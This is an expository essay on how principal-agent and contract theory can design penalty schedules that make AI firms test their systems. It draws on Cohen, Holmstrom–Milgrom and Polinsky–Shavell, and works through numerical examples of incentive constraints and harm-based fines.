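# Principal-agent models of AI evaluation requirements and the penalties that enforce them

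## The regulator, the firm and the contract between them

A principal-agent model describes a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it, bears the cost and knows more than the principal about how it went. Economists have used such models since the 1970s to study wages, insurance, sharecropping and pollution control. The models also fit a government regulator (the principal) that wants artificial intelligence (AI) firms (the agents) to test their systems for dangers and defects. This testing, usually called evaluation, costs the firm money, and the regulator sees little of it. Penalties are one way to make the firm do it properly anyway. Contract theory, the branch of economics that includes these models, offers a method for working out which penalties would work and how large they would have to be.

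### An insurer and a driver

Car insurance is a small-scale example of the principal-agent problem. The insurer is the principal. It pays for accidents, so it wants its customers to drive carefully. The driver is the agent. Once his policy covers every repair in full, he has less reason to slow down in the rain, and the insurer isn't there to see whether he does.

Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when the agent's costly action is hidden from the principal. *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) traces the phrase to the insurance trade and suggests reading it as the danger that an agent restrained only by his morals will not behave as he ought. Insurers did once regard it as an ethical failing. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) recounts that Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economics in 1963 with some of its moral connotation, and that Mark Pauly objected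 in 1968 that people who pay nothing for a thing naturally use more of it. Later theory has followed Pauly in treating the behaviour as a response to incentives rather than a moral failing. The driver and the AI firm in these models both compare what care costs them with what they gain from it.

The insurer's usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each repair bill that the driver pays himself. Suppose careful driving costs him the equivalent of 100 dollars a year in time and trouble and lowers his chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent. With full cover, he gains nothing by taking care. With a deductible of D dollars, care saves him an average of 0.05 × D a year, so he will take care once D reaches 2,000 dollars. The insurer still does not see him drive, but the deductible ties his payments to accidents, which the insurer does see and which careful driving makes rarer.

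Laffont and Martimort write that a principal-agent problem arises only when the parties want different things and one has information that the other lacks. Moral hazard also requires outcomes to depend partly on chance. Careful drivers sometimes crash and reckless ones often get home safely, so an insurer cannot infer from an accident how the person was driving. If careful drivers never crashed, every crash would prove carelessness and the insurer could refuse to pay.

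A firm's testing, like a driver's care, is hard for a regulator to judge from outcomes alone. A firm may test thoroughly and still release an AI system that does serious damage, or barely test and go for years without trouble. Unlike driving, evaluation tends to leave test logs and reports that an inspector can read, but they are imperfect evidence, and reading them takes staff and time. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, call such a noisy estimate of the agent's action a monitor, and much of the theory concerns when a monitor is worth having.

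A regulator may be unable to observe what a firm does, a problem economists call moral hazard. The firm may also have known all along, whatever testing it did, that its system is more dangerous than others, which economists treat as a separate problem called adverse selection. An AI firm plausibly has both advantages over its regulator. Moral hazard is the one that bears directly on evaluation effort, the resources a firm puts into testing its system, because the firm chooses its effort and penalties can change that choice.

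### Why a penalty schedule counts as a contract

No AI firm signs an agreement with its regulator about fines, but economists use the word "contract" more loosely than lawyers do. Harris and Raviv define a contract as a function that links what the agent ends up with to things both parties can observe afterwards. A schedule of fines fits this definition if the regulator publishes it in advance. Cohen (1985), in *Optimal Enforcement Strategy to Prevent Oil Spills*, accordingly treats the penalty for a spill as the contract between government and polluter, and credits the idea to the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell observed in 1979 that a strict liability rule, under which a firm pays for an accident whatever care it took, amounts to a contract that depends only on the outcome, while a negligence rule amounts to a contract that depends on evidence of the firm's care.

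The regulator announces in advance what a firm will pay for each thing the regulator may observe. This schedule can fairly be called an enforcement contract, because the firm accepts it by doing business. In Laffont and Martimort's basic model, the principal likewise makes one offer, which the agent can only accept or reject.

The regulator's arrangement with the firm differs from an ordinary contract in two ways. An employer pays a worker, but a regulator pays the firm nothing, and the firm submits to the schedule in return for the chance to earn money from customers. Firms also lobby over rules before legislators adopt them, which a take-it-or-leave-it offer doesn't allow for. Neither difference changes the central mechanism, in which a party chooses its conduct based on payments it knows about beforehand.

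An enforceable contract can depend only on what a third party, such as a court, can establish. Rasmusen points out that no court could enforce a client's promise to pay a barber 50 dollars if the haircut is "especially good" and 10 dollars otherwise. A fine for "inadequate" evaluation raises nearly the same problem, unless the regulator has specified beforehand which tests the firm must run and what records it must keep. Vague requirements therefore leave the regulator with less that it can penalize.

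### The order of play and the two constraints

The model runs in five steps, which follow the timing that Laffont and Martimort give for moral hazard in general.

1. The regulator announces the enforcement contract.
2. The firm decides whether to operate under it or leave the market.
3. If it stays, the firm chooses its evaluation effort, written e and measured in money. The regulator does not see this choice.
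4. Chance takes its course. A harm occurs or it does not, and if it does, investigators trace it to the firm with probability d. Separately, with probability q, an inspector checks the firm's evaluations and finds them in order, deficient or missing.
5. The firm pays whatever the contract attaches to those events.

The firm owes a harm-based penalty for a traced harm, and it owes an act-based penalty for a failed inspection even if no one has been harmed.

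The firm already knows the schedule when it chooses e, so the regulator can reason backwards. For each schedule it might announce, it predicts how a profit-seeking firm would respond, then picks the schedule whose predicted response it likes best. This works only if the firm believes the regulator will collect the penalty in step 5, because a penalty it expects the regulator to waive has no effect on step 3.

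To write this down, let R be what the firm earns from its system before paying for evaluation or penalties. Let T(e) be the expected penalty, meaning the average amount the firm will pay, over all the ways chance could fall out, if it spends e on evaluation. Assume also that the firm is risk neutral: it cares about averages and is indifferent between losing one million dollars for certain and running a one-in-ten risk of losing ten million. Its expected profit is then

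R − e − T(e).

R does not vary with e here, which leaves out the firm's own commercial reasons for testing. Call the effort the regulator wants e*. The incentive constraint is the condition that the firm finds e* at least as profitable as any other level of effort:

R − e* − T(e*) ≥ R − e − T(e), for every possible e.

R appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

T(e) − T(e*) ≥ e* − e.

If the firm spends less than e*, the right-hand side is the money it saves and the left-hand side is the resulting increase in its expected penalty, which must be at least as large as the saving. The inequality must also hold for efforts above e*. Otherwise, penalties could fall so steeply with additional testing that the firm would spend more than the regulator wants, just to reduce its expected penalty.

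Only differences in T(e) matter to this constraint. A charge of one million dollars on every AI firm, whatever its conduct, would raise T(e) and T(e*) equally and leave effort unchanged. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, makes the same point about incentive contracts generally. They are meant to give the agent a higher expected payoff from the right action than from the wrong one, and either rewards or punishments can do this. In one of his examples, a company wants an executive to make an effort that costs the executive 10. The effort raises the chance of a good profit from 50 to 90 per cent, so the executive's pay after a good result must exceed his pay after a bad one by at least 25, since 0.4 × 25 = 10. The driver's deductible was calculated the same way, by dividing the cost of care by the change in probability that care produces.

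The flat charge does matter to the participation constraint, the condition that the firm prefers operating under the contract to leaving the market. If leaving brings a profit of zero, the condition is

R − e* − T(e*) ≥ 0.

In *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement*, a study of the United States Coast Guard and the ship owners it polices, Gawande and Bohara (2005) state that an owner's expected profit from a vessel must stay above some floor, such as the point of bankruptcy. A penalty schedule can therefore give a firm a strong incentive to evaluate its system and still drive it out of business. The public is better off when a firm leaves the market if its system is worth less to everyone concerned than the cost of testing it plus the harm that testing does not prevent. The regulator has a problem when a heavy schedule drives out firms whose systems are worth more than that.

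### First-best and second-best

Economists judge a contract against two standards. The first-best is the outcome the regulator would reach if it could observe and command effort at no cost. The second-best is the best outcome it can reach given what it cannot observe or enforce by contract. Rasmusen calls the difference in welfare between them the cost of the agency problem.

Laffont and Martimort show that hidden effort costs the principal nothing when the agent is risk neutral and can pay whatever the contract demands. The principal sets a reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones, far enough apart to make effort worthwhile and at levels that on average just cover the agent's cost of effort. Harris and Raviv prove a related result, that the principal gains nothing by observing a risk-neutral agent's action. They replace any contract that depends on the agent's action with one under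 which the agent keeps the whole payoff and pays the principal a fixed sum, equal to what the principal would have received on average under the old contract. The principal is no worse off. The agent now gains or loses every dollar by which its effort raises or lowers the payoff, so it has no reason to hold back, and it can do at least as well as before.

Applied literally to regulation, this would mean that a government never needs to inspect a risk-neutral firm, provided it has some chance of catching the firm after a harm and can make the penalty large enough. Cohen draws this conclusion but notes that governments still spend a good deal on monitoring. The simplest model must therefore be missing something.

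The literature usually leaves out risk aversion and limited liability. A driver buys insurance to avoid risk, and raising the deductible gives some of that risk back, so the insurer usually compromises between good incentives and good cover. A small AI firm whose founders have most of their wealth in it may be similarly averse to a large, uncertain fine. Limited liability is a ceiling, set by law or by the firm's assets, on what the firm can be made to pay. Any part of a penalty above that ceiling does not deter the firm. Regulators also have to spend public money to trace harms and inspect firms.

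### Gupta's question about AI evaluations

Principal-agent theory is decades old but has barely been applied to AI evaluation. In *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, Gupta (2025) asks how regulators and developers can move the industry towards accountability, given the limits of evaluations. The paper is a three-page doctoral abstract from Carnegie Mellon University, published in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

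Gupta starts from earlier work with Jessica Hullman and Hariharan Subramonyam on how a development team decides what to evaluate. They described a team that weighs the information an evaluation yields against the harm it may do. Their example of such harm is Tesla's testing of self-driving software on public roads, which critics have linked to crashes. Regulation constrains the team's choices. Because regulators and developers have different interests, Gupta proposes to study them as principal and agent, drawing on Cohen's work on oil spills.

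The proposal combines a mechanism that confirms firms carry out regular evaluations with one that penalises instances of harm. Gupta wants both because safety researchers ask for monitoring that identifies risks and for scrutiny of general-purpose systems once people are using them. A regulator with only the harm penalty could not act until damage had occurred. If it only checked evaluations, it could not penalise a firm that met the evaluation requirements but whose system still caused harm.

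Gawande and Bohara had already combined the two in an optimal contract for the Coast Guard, with penalties for the amount of oil spilled and for failing to comply beforehand. They believed theirs was the first study to build a contract on both kinds of check. Gupta applies the combination to AI and asks whether an optimal enforcement contract exists there, meaning one whose penalty amounts lead developers to choose the evaluation effort the regulator prefers.

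Gupta thinks this is possible, but the abstract only outlines the research and does not solve a model. It gives no profit function for the developer, no formula for either penalty, and no conditions under which the conjecture would hold. Standard theory supports the conjecture for a risk-neutral firm with unlimited means, but the evaluation check would be redundant for such a firm, so the argument for having both mechanisms must rest on harder cases. Gupta does not appear to have published a full paper on the model since. The closest later work is *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), which treats AI regulation as a problem of mechanism design, the theory of writing rules for people who will respond to them strategically.

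### A firm in numbers

An example makes the constraints easier to follow. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not estimates of what AI evaluation costs or how often AI systems cause harm.

A firm is about to release an AI system and spends e million dollars on evaluating it. The probability that the system then causes one serious harm is

p(e) = 0.10 · exp(−e/2),

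where exp is the exponential function. With no evaluation the probability is 10 per cent, and every additional two million dollars cuts it to a little over a third of what it was. The first tests find the most and later ones find less. The formula also assumes that the firm repairs what its tests turn up, since a test whose result everyone ignores prevents nothing. If the harm occurs it costs 200 million dollars, and all of that cost falls on people outside the firm. Investigators trace the harm to the firm with probability d = 0.5.

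Suppose first that there is no penalty, so T(e) is zero at every level of effort and the firm's expected profit is R − e. Each dollar spent on evaluation lowers that profit by a dollar, so the firm spends nothing. It releases the system with a 10 per cent chance of serious harm, and the expected harm is 0.10 × 200 = 20 million dollars.

The regulator counts the cost of evaluation and the harm together. In millions of dollars, total cost is

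C(e) = e + 200 · p(e) = e + 20 · exp(−e/2).

Penalties do not appear in this sum. A fine moves money from the firm to the government and uses up no resources in itself, and Cohen leaves fines out of the social account for the same reason. To find the lowest total cost, set the derivative of C(e) to zero:

1 − 10 · exp(−e/2) = 0, so that exp(e/2) = 10 and e* = 2 · ln 10 ≈ 4.6.

The first dollar spent on evaluation prevents about ten dollars of expected harm. The return shrinks as spending rises. At $4.6 million, one more dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, and testing beyond that point costs more than the harm it prevents.

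| Evaluation effort e (million dollars) | Probability of harm | Expected harm (million dollars) | Total cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.4 | 8.4 |

The first-best effort in this example is therefore about 4.6 million dollars. The tracing probability of 0.5 does not affect this figure, because the damage is the same whether or not anyone learns who caused it, but it will matter once the firm's payments depend on being caught. Even at the first-best, one release in a hundred ends in serious harm, so harm alone would not prove that the firm had neglected its testing. Total cost is rather flat around the minimum, so a regulator that misjudges e* slightly loses little. A firm that spends 4 million or 6 million dollars comes within half a million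 of the best result. A firm that spends nothing saves itself 4.6 million dollars but leaves other people with 18 million more in expected harm.

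## Evaluation effort and why firms choose less of it than regulators want

In the example of the AI firm, spending 4.6 million dollars on evaluation cuts the chance of serious harm from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but only if the firm runs the tests, understands the results and acts on them. The firm may have reasons to stop short at each of these steps.

### Effort, result, report and repair

Evaluation effort, e, covers the hours a firm's staff spend designing tests for one system, running them and reading the output, as well as computing time and the fees of outside testers. It excludes sales the firm loses because testing delays the launch. Those losses are a cost to the firm, but they don't measure effort, since a firm could delay a launch for three months without testing the system.

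Effort is separate from the result, the report and the repair. The result is what the tests find, which depends on the system and on luck as well as on spending. The report is what the firm tells others about the result. The repair is what the firm does in response, such as retraining the system, restricting who can use it or cancelling the release. A rule can require any one of these without requiring the others. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, give an example from outside AI. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires United States federal agencies to study and document the environmental effects of their plans, but not to choose the least damaging option.

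The example's formula can be split up to show what repair contributes. Suppose that one system in ten contains a flaw that will cause the harm if the firm releases it unrepaired. Tests costing e million dollars find the flaw, where there is one, with probability 1 − exp(−e/2), which is 90 per cent at 4.6 million. Let r be the probability that the firm repairs a flaw it has found. The probability of harm is then

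p(e, r) = 0.10 · [1 − r · (1 − exp(−e/2))].

If the firm repairs everything it finds (r = 1), this is the original formula. If it repairs half of what it finds, 4.6 million dollars of testing lowers the probability only to 5.5 per cent. If it repairs nothing, the probability stays at 10 per cent however much it spends, and the same 4.6 million dollars of testing raises its total cost from 20 million dollars to 24.6 million.

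Repair is therefore a second hidden action. A regulator can see from the test logs that the firm looked for flaws, but will find it harder to tell whether the firm fixed them properly. Suppose that repairing the flaw delays the launch and sends 20 million dollars of sales to rivals. Without penalties, the firm loses nothing by releasing without the repair, although the release will certainly cost outsiders 200 million dollars. A penalty for skipping tests does not affect this decision, because the firm has already run them.

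Gupta and colleagues build the same dependence into their measure of an evaluation's value, which is a team's utility after its best response to the findings minus its utility if it does nothing. If the best response is to do nothing, the value is zero. Their example is software that predicts which students will drop out of school. Critics complain that developers check the predictions' accuracy but pay much less attention to whether the predictions lead to effective help.

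### What a development team weighs

Before any of this, a team has to choose its tests. Gupta and colleagues describe the choice with a utility function, a single score by which the team ranks its options. For an evaluation a, the score is

u(a) = E[information gain] − Σ wⱼ · E[harm of type j] − E[cost].

E stands for an expected value, since the team chooses its tests before it knows the results. The harms are those caused by the testing itself, such as loss of privacy or injury to bystanders, and the weight wⱼ is how much the team cares about harms of type j.

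Testing can do harm in less obvious ways than Tesla's trials on public roads. People who label the output of adversarial tests may have to read disturbing text all day. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 600,000 users for a week without telling them, and critics objected once they learned of it. Forecasts of harm can also be badly wrong. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on its chatbot Tay before putting it on Twitter in 2016, and still had to withdraw it within 24 hours.

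Gupta and colleagues offer the framework as a way to organise these choices and derive no new theorems from it. The example below uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, to illustrate what the framework implies for regulation. A team can run benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks that produce a score), add red-teaming (experts trying to make the system fail), or skip both and try the system out on the public. The team gives harm to outsiders a quarter of its true weight.

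| Option | Information gain | Harm from testing | Cost | Team's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks only | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Benchmarks and offline red-teaming | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Live trial on the public | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Without regulation, the team runs the live trial. If the regulator only bans live trials, the team switches to benchmarks and learns less than half as much. Making the firm pay in full for harm done during testing has the same result, because the live trial's utility drops to 1.0 million dollars while the benchmarks' stays at 2.0 million. The team does the red-teaming only if the regulator requires it. Its utility is then 2.7 million dollars lower than with the live trial and 0.7 million lower than with benchmarks alone. The average penalty for breaking the rule must be at least as large as whichever loss applies.

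Here, a mandate removes options from the team's list. Gupta and colleagues note that a company may already have shortened the list by setting a maximum budget or a ceiling on expected harm. If the company's cap is $4 million, no option satisfies both the cap and the red-teaming rule, so the company must raise the cap, break the rule or withdraw the system.

Gupta and colleagues also expect cost to lead firms to run fewer evaluations than regulators prefer. They cite a 2021 analysis of 130 AI medical devices approved by the United States Food and Drug Administration, which found that 93 had not been evaluated at more than one site. Testing at a single hospital does not show how a device will perform on different patients elsewhere.

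### The firm's own reasons to test, and not to

A firm with no regulator would still do some testing, because it wants to protect its reputation by finding faults before they annoy customers. Liability is another reason to test. In the late 1960s, American courts began to hold carmakers responsible for injuries that a car's design had made worse, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for crash tests, in which a single dummy can cost between $100,000 and $1 million.

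Reputation motivates firms less when buyers cannot tell why a product failed. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a car owner trying to work out why the brakes wore out early. Someone harmed by an AI system may have even less information about the cause, and may never have been a customer.

The basic model left out commercial motives by holding the firm's earnings R constant. To put them back, suppose that testing turns up everyday faults which the firm fixes cheaply, and that this wins customers from rivals:

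R(e) = R₀ + 4 · (1 − exp(−e/2)).

The firm now tests until another dollar of testing brings in only a dollar of earnings, which happens when 2 · exp(−e/2) = 1, so e = 2 · ln 2 ≈ 1.4 million dollars. The regulator still wants 4.6 million, since customers who move between firms add no social benefit. The extra testing costs the firm 3.2 million but earns it another 1.6 million, so the expected penalty for stopping at 1.4 million needs to exceed the penalty at 4.6 million by only 1.6 million. A calculation that left out these earnings would put the required gap at 3.2 million.

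Firms also have reasons to avoid testing besides its monetary cost. Testing can delay a release, and a finding can create a legal duty or become evidence in court. Drug, medical device, car and tobacco companies have been sued over risks they knew about and did not disclose, and a firm that never ran a test has no record of its results that could be used in such a case.

Suppose the law requires firms to repair any serious flaw they know about, and says nothing about looking for one. Repair costs the firm 20 million dollars in lost sales, and the flaw is present in one system in ten, so knowing about it costs the firm on average

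K(e) = 0.10 · (1 − exp(−e/2)) · 20 = 2 · (1 − exp(−e/2)).

This cancels half of the commercial gain from testing. The remaining gain, 2 · (1 − exp(−e/2)), grows by less than a dollar for every dollar spent, so the firm's voluntary spending on testing falls from 1.4 million dollars to zero. The duty to repair therefore never applies. The difference in expected penalties needed to make the firm spend 4.6 million on testing rises from 1.6 to 2.8 million.

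### When a duty to disclose reduces testing

Economists have studied a closely related problem in consumer markets, where the duty is to tell buyers about a product's risks. Their work starts from a result called unraveling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose every seller knows the quality of its own product and can prove it for free. The best seller discloses its quality to set itself apart. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse on average, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the worst. On this reasoning, a disclosure law is unnecessary. Dranove and Jin list the assumptions behind the result, including that sellers already know their own quality.

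In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) asked whether a seller that does not know its product's quality would choose to test it. They found, paradoxically, that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a disclosure law, a silent firm might be hiding a bad result, so suspicious buyers push it to test and show them the results. With a law that firms obey, silence means that the firm has not tested, and buyers treat its product as average. Dranove and Jin illustrate the danger with a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever they found.

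Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyzed the case where testing costs some firms more than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose buyers will pay 100 dollars for a product, minus the harm they expect from it. Half of all products are safe and half cause 40 dollars of harm, so the expected harm from an untested product is 20 dollars.

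With mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests can charge 100 dollars if the product is safe and 60 if it is not, an average of 80. A firm that does not test also charges 80. Testing doesn't raise the firm's average price, so even a small cost will deter the firm from testing.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test. Of every 100 firms, 25 find that their products are safe and say so. The other 75 stay silent, 50 because they never tested and 25 because they are hiding a bad result. The average harm among the silent firms' products is (50 × 20 + 25 × 40) / 75, or about 26.7 dollars, so buyers pay them 73.3. A firm that tests receives 100 dollars half the time and 73.3 the other half, an average of 86.7, which is 13.3 dollars more per unit than it would receive without testing. Half the firms will therefore test if half of them can do it for less than that.

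Voluntary disclosure raises the value of testing because a firm can withhold bad results, and because a firm with no results to disclose suffers when buyers suspect it of hiding something. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, the incentive to test is always stronger under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure.

In the example, testing only redistributes money, because buyers buy the product whatever they learn. Polinsky and Shavell let demand vary, so information changes who buys. Buyers then benefit from mandatory disclosure because they learn firms' bad test results, and from voluntary disclosure because firms test more and so produce more good news. Either rule can be better for the public, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which. With a straight-line demand curve, a firm under mandatory disclosure gains exactly half the social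 value of its test results, which is a reason to expect too little testing. With other demand curves, the firm's gain can exceed the social value.

The result depends on several conditions, and the most important for a regulator is that the state cannot control testing directly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if it could, a duty to disclose would do no harm, because firms would have to acquire the information anyway. They consider existing testing rules too narrow to give the state that control. For example, bicycle makers in the United States must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

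The effect of the two disclosure rules also depends on liability. Under a negligence rule, firms take the required care and so pay nothing for accidents. Buyers still bear the risk, and the analysis is unchanged. Under strict liability, firms compensate every injured buyer, so buyers have no reason to care about the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This equivalence requires full compensation. If investigators trace only half of all harms, as in the AI firm's case, people can expect to recover only half their losses.

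Unlike the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model, an AI firm does its serious harm to people who never bought its product. Firms in the model test voluntarily because the market rewards good results, but that reward is likely to be weak for AI firms because customers may pay little extra for proof that a system is safe for strangers. A duty to report dangerous findings to a regulator would still make testing less attractive, because the findings can lead to repairs, delay and penalties. A regulator that wants the reports therefore has to require the testing as well.

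Firms that are required to test their models may still be able to choose which test to use. *Test Design* models a market in which sellers choose what information to provide. Simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate that market, and a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard needed to pass. If AI firms choose their own evaluations, a regulator may similarly see many passes against low standards, even if no firm selectively reports favourable results.

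### Benchmarks, red-teaming and the multitask problem

Even if the regulator lists the tests a firm must run, some will be easier to specify than others. It can count the benchmark tasks a firm ran and check the scores, but red-teaming has no natural unit. Ten experts may spend a month on it, and their logs can look much the same whether or not they were imaginative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In this setting, incentives also draw the agent's attention away from unrewarded tasks.

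In the simplest version the agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. For a risk-neutral agent, the best incentive α on the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more measured effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the agent's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the tasks do not compete, this ratio is zero and the principal should reward measured effort at its full value. The more they compete, the weaker the incentive should be. If doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the incentive should be stronger than B₁.

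Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work, and the two compete for the agent's attention, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no incentive, even to a risk-neutral agent. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although homeowners hate delay. Such a reward would make builders hurry, and homeowners have no good way to measure care and attention to detail. The proof assumes that the agent does some work even without an incentive in the contract, as the AI firm does when it tests for commercial reasons.

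The AI firm's numbers can be divided between the two kinds of testing. Suppose that half of the dangerous flaws are of a kind that only benchmarks find and half of a kind that only red-teaming finds. If the firm spends b million dollars on benchmarks and g million on red-teaming, and repairs everything it finds at no cost, the probability of harm is

p = 0.05 · exp(−b) + 0.05 · exp(−g).

An even split gives the same formula as before. The regulator wants the firm to spend 2.3 million dollars on each, but the firm's commercial motives lead it to spend 0.7 million on each. The regulator then introduces a penalty that depends only on benchmark spending.

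| Case | Benchmarks (million dollars) | Red-teaming (million dollars) | Probability of harm | Testing cost plus expected harm (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own choice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.0% | 11.4 |
| Benchmark penalty, fixed testing budget | 1.4 | 0 | 6.3% | 13.9 |
| Benchmark penalty, red-teaming unaffected | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.0% | 9.0 |
| First-best | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.0% | 6.6 |

The second row describes a firm whose few specialists do both the benchmarking and the red-teaming and cannot delay the launch. Under the rule, it moves all its testing money into benchmarks, and the system becomes more dangerous than before. At the firm's original choice, another dollar spent on either kind of testing prevents about five dollars of expected harm. Moving money from red-teaming to benchmarks therefore has no net benefit at first, and each further dollar moved increases expected harm.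 Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives an incentive of 5 − 5 = 0 at the original choice.

The third row describes a firm that hires more people to meet the benchmark requirement and leaves its red team unchanged. The rule lowers expected harm considerably in this case. If the firm raises its benchmark spending to 2.3 million dollars, expected harm falls as long as it still spends more than about 0.1 million on red-teaming. The rule raises expected harm only if the firm treats its testing budget as fixed or almost entirely abandons red-teaming. A regulator choosing a benchmark rule would therefore want to know how firms set their testing budgets and whether the same people run both kinds of test.

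Badly aimed rules can also backfire in other ways. Researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon modelled how regulation affects companies' investment in AI safety in a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that poorly targeted or insufficiently strict rules can give companies perverse incentives, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*. Their study is theoretical, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's, and does not measure how often this happens.

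As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal should group the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another, with weak ones. If one teacher drills basic skills and another teaches writing, a bonus for test scores no longer takes time from writing. A regulator could apply this by requiring a red team with its own staff and budget, or one from outside the firm, although a team that the firm pays has incentives of its own. The regulator can check that the team exists and has access to the system, but it can't easily check how hard the team tries. A penalty for harm gives the firm a reason to make the effort that inspectors can't measure, because the firm pays the same penalty for the same harm whether careless red-teaming missed the flaw or a skipped benchmark would have caught it.

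## Penalties for harm

Mark Cohen worked out how large a regulator's penalty for an oil spill should be in a 1985 working paper, which became an article in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 1987. His penalty is the sum of the damage and the cleanup cost, divided by the probability that the authorities find out who spilled the oil.

### Why the regulator divides by the probability of detection

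In Cohen's model, a shipping firm spends e on preventing spills. Spending more makes spills rarer or smaller but cannot rule them out. A spill of size x costs the firm v(x), mainly the value of the lost oil. The oil that stays in the water does damage H(x) to other people, and removing the rest costs G(x). The authorities trace the spill to the firm with probability d(x), which may depend on the spill's size.

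Society bears all of these costs. On average they come to

e + E[v(x) + H(x) + G(x)],

where E is the average over all the spills that might happen when the firm spends e. The regulator wants the level of e that makes this sum smallest. The firm, however, cares only about its own costs. If it pays a penalty F(x) whenever the authorities trace a spill to it, those costs average

e + E[v(x) + d(x) · F(x)].

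Now let the regulator set

F(x) = [H(x) + G(x)] / d(x).

The probability d(x) cancels, so the expected penalty for a spill of size x is H(x) + G(x). The firm's expected cost then equals society's at every level of e, so a risk-neutral firm that minimises its own cost also minimises society's. The regulator does not have to work out the best level of e itself.

If the authorities trace half of all spills, the penalty is twice the damage and cleanup cost. Every firm then expects to pay for the full damage when it decides how careful to be, even though firms whose spills are traced pay double and firms whose spills go untraced pay nothing.

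The penalty does not depend on how careful the firm was, so the regulator need not spend anything on checking the firm's precautions. Cohen distinguishes this spending from money spent on finding the source of a spill. The regulator needs some chance of finding the source, because no penalty works if that chance, d, is zero. But the Coast Guard will notice some spills while doing its other work, and the people affected will report others.

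Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit Gary Becker, in a 1968 article on crime, with the first formal statement of the enforcement problem. Cohen treats Becker's problem as a special case of his own, in which harm occurs if and only if someone breaks the law. A tanker, however, may spill oil in a storm although its crew did everything right, so a regulator can know which tanker spilled the oil without knowing whether anyone was careless. Cohen showed that the regulator does not need to know, because the same penalty produces the right amount of care even when harm depends partly on luck.

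### The AI firm's penalty

The AI firm's system causes harm with probability 0.10 · exp(−e/2). The harm costs outsiders 200 million dollars, and investigators trace it with probability 0.5. Cohen's formula gives a penalty of 200 / 0.5 = 400 million dollars.

To see how the firm responds to any penalty F, in millions of dollars, write down its expected cost:

e + 0.5 · F · 0.10 · exp(−e/2) = e + 0.05 · F · exp(−e/2).

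Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(e/2) = F/40, so the firm chooses

e = 2 · ln(F/40), or nothing if F is 40 or less.

The probability of harm at that effort is 4/F.

| Penalty (million dollars) | Evaluation effort (million dollars) | Probability of harm | Effort plus expected harm (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 0 | 10% | 20.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4% | 9.8 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 2% | 7.2 |
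| 400 | 4.6 | 1% | 6.6 |
| 800 | 6.0 | 0.5% | 7.0 |

A firm facing a penalty of 40 million dollars does no testing, because the first dollar spent on testing lowers the expected penalty by only one dollar and each later dollar lowers it by less. Above that level, halving the probability of harm requires doubling the penalty. A regulator that wants a probability of 0.5 per cent needs a penalty of 800 million dollars, which would be the right amount if the harm cost 400 million.

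The incentive constraint requires the penalty to make the regulator's preferred effort more profitable for the firm than every alternative, including efforts just below the target. A penalty of about 102 million dollars would make spending the preferred 4.6 million more profitable than doing nothing, but the firm would do better still by spending 1.9 million. Only a penalty of 400 million makes 4.6 million the firm's best choice.

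The same reasoning gives the penalty for any target effort ê, provided that testing has diminishing returns:

F = 1 / (d · |p′(ê)|).

Here |p′(ê)| is the rate at which extra spending lowers the probability of harm once the firm has reached the target. At a target of 4.6 million dollars, the rate is half a percentage point per million dollars, so F = 1 / (0.5 × 0.005) = 400. At 6 million dollars, the rate is half as large, so the penalty is twice as high. For the AI firm, the formula simplifies to F = 40 · exp(ê/2).

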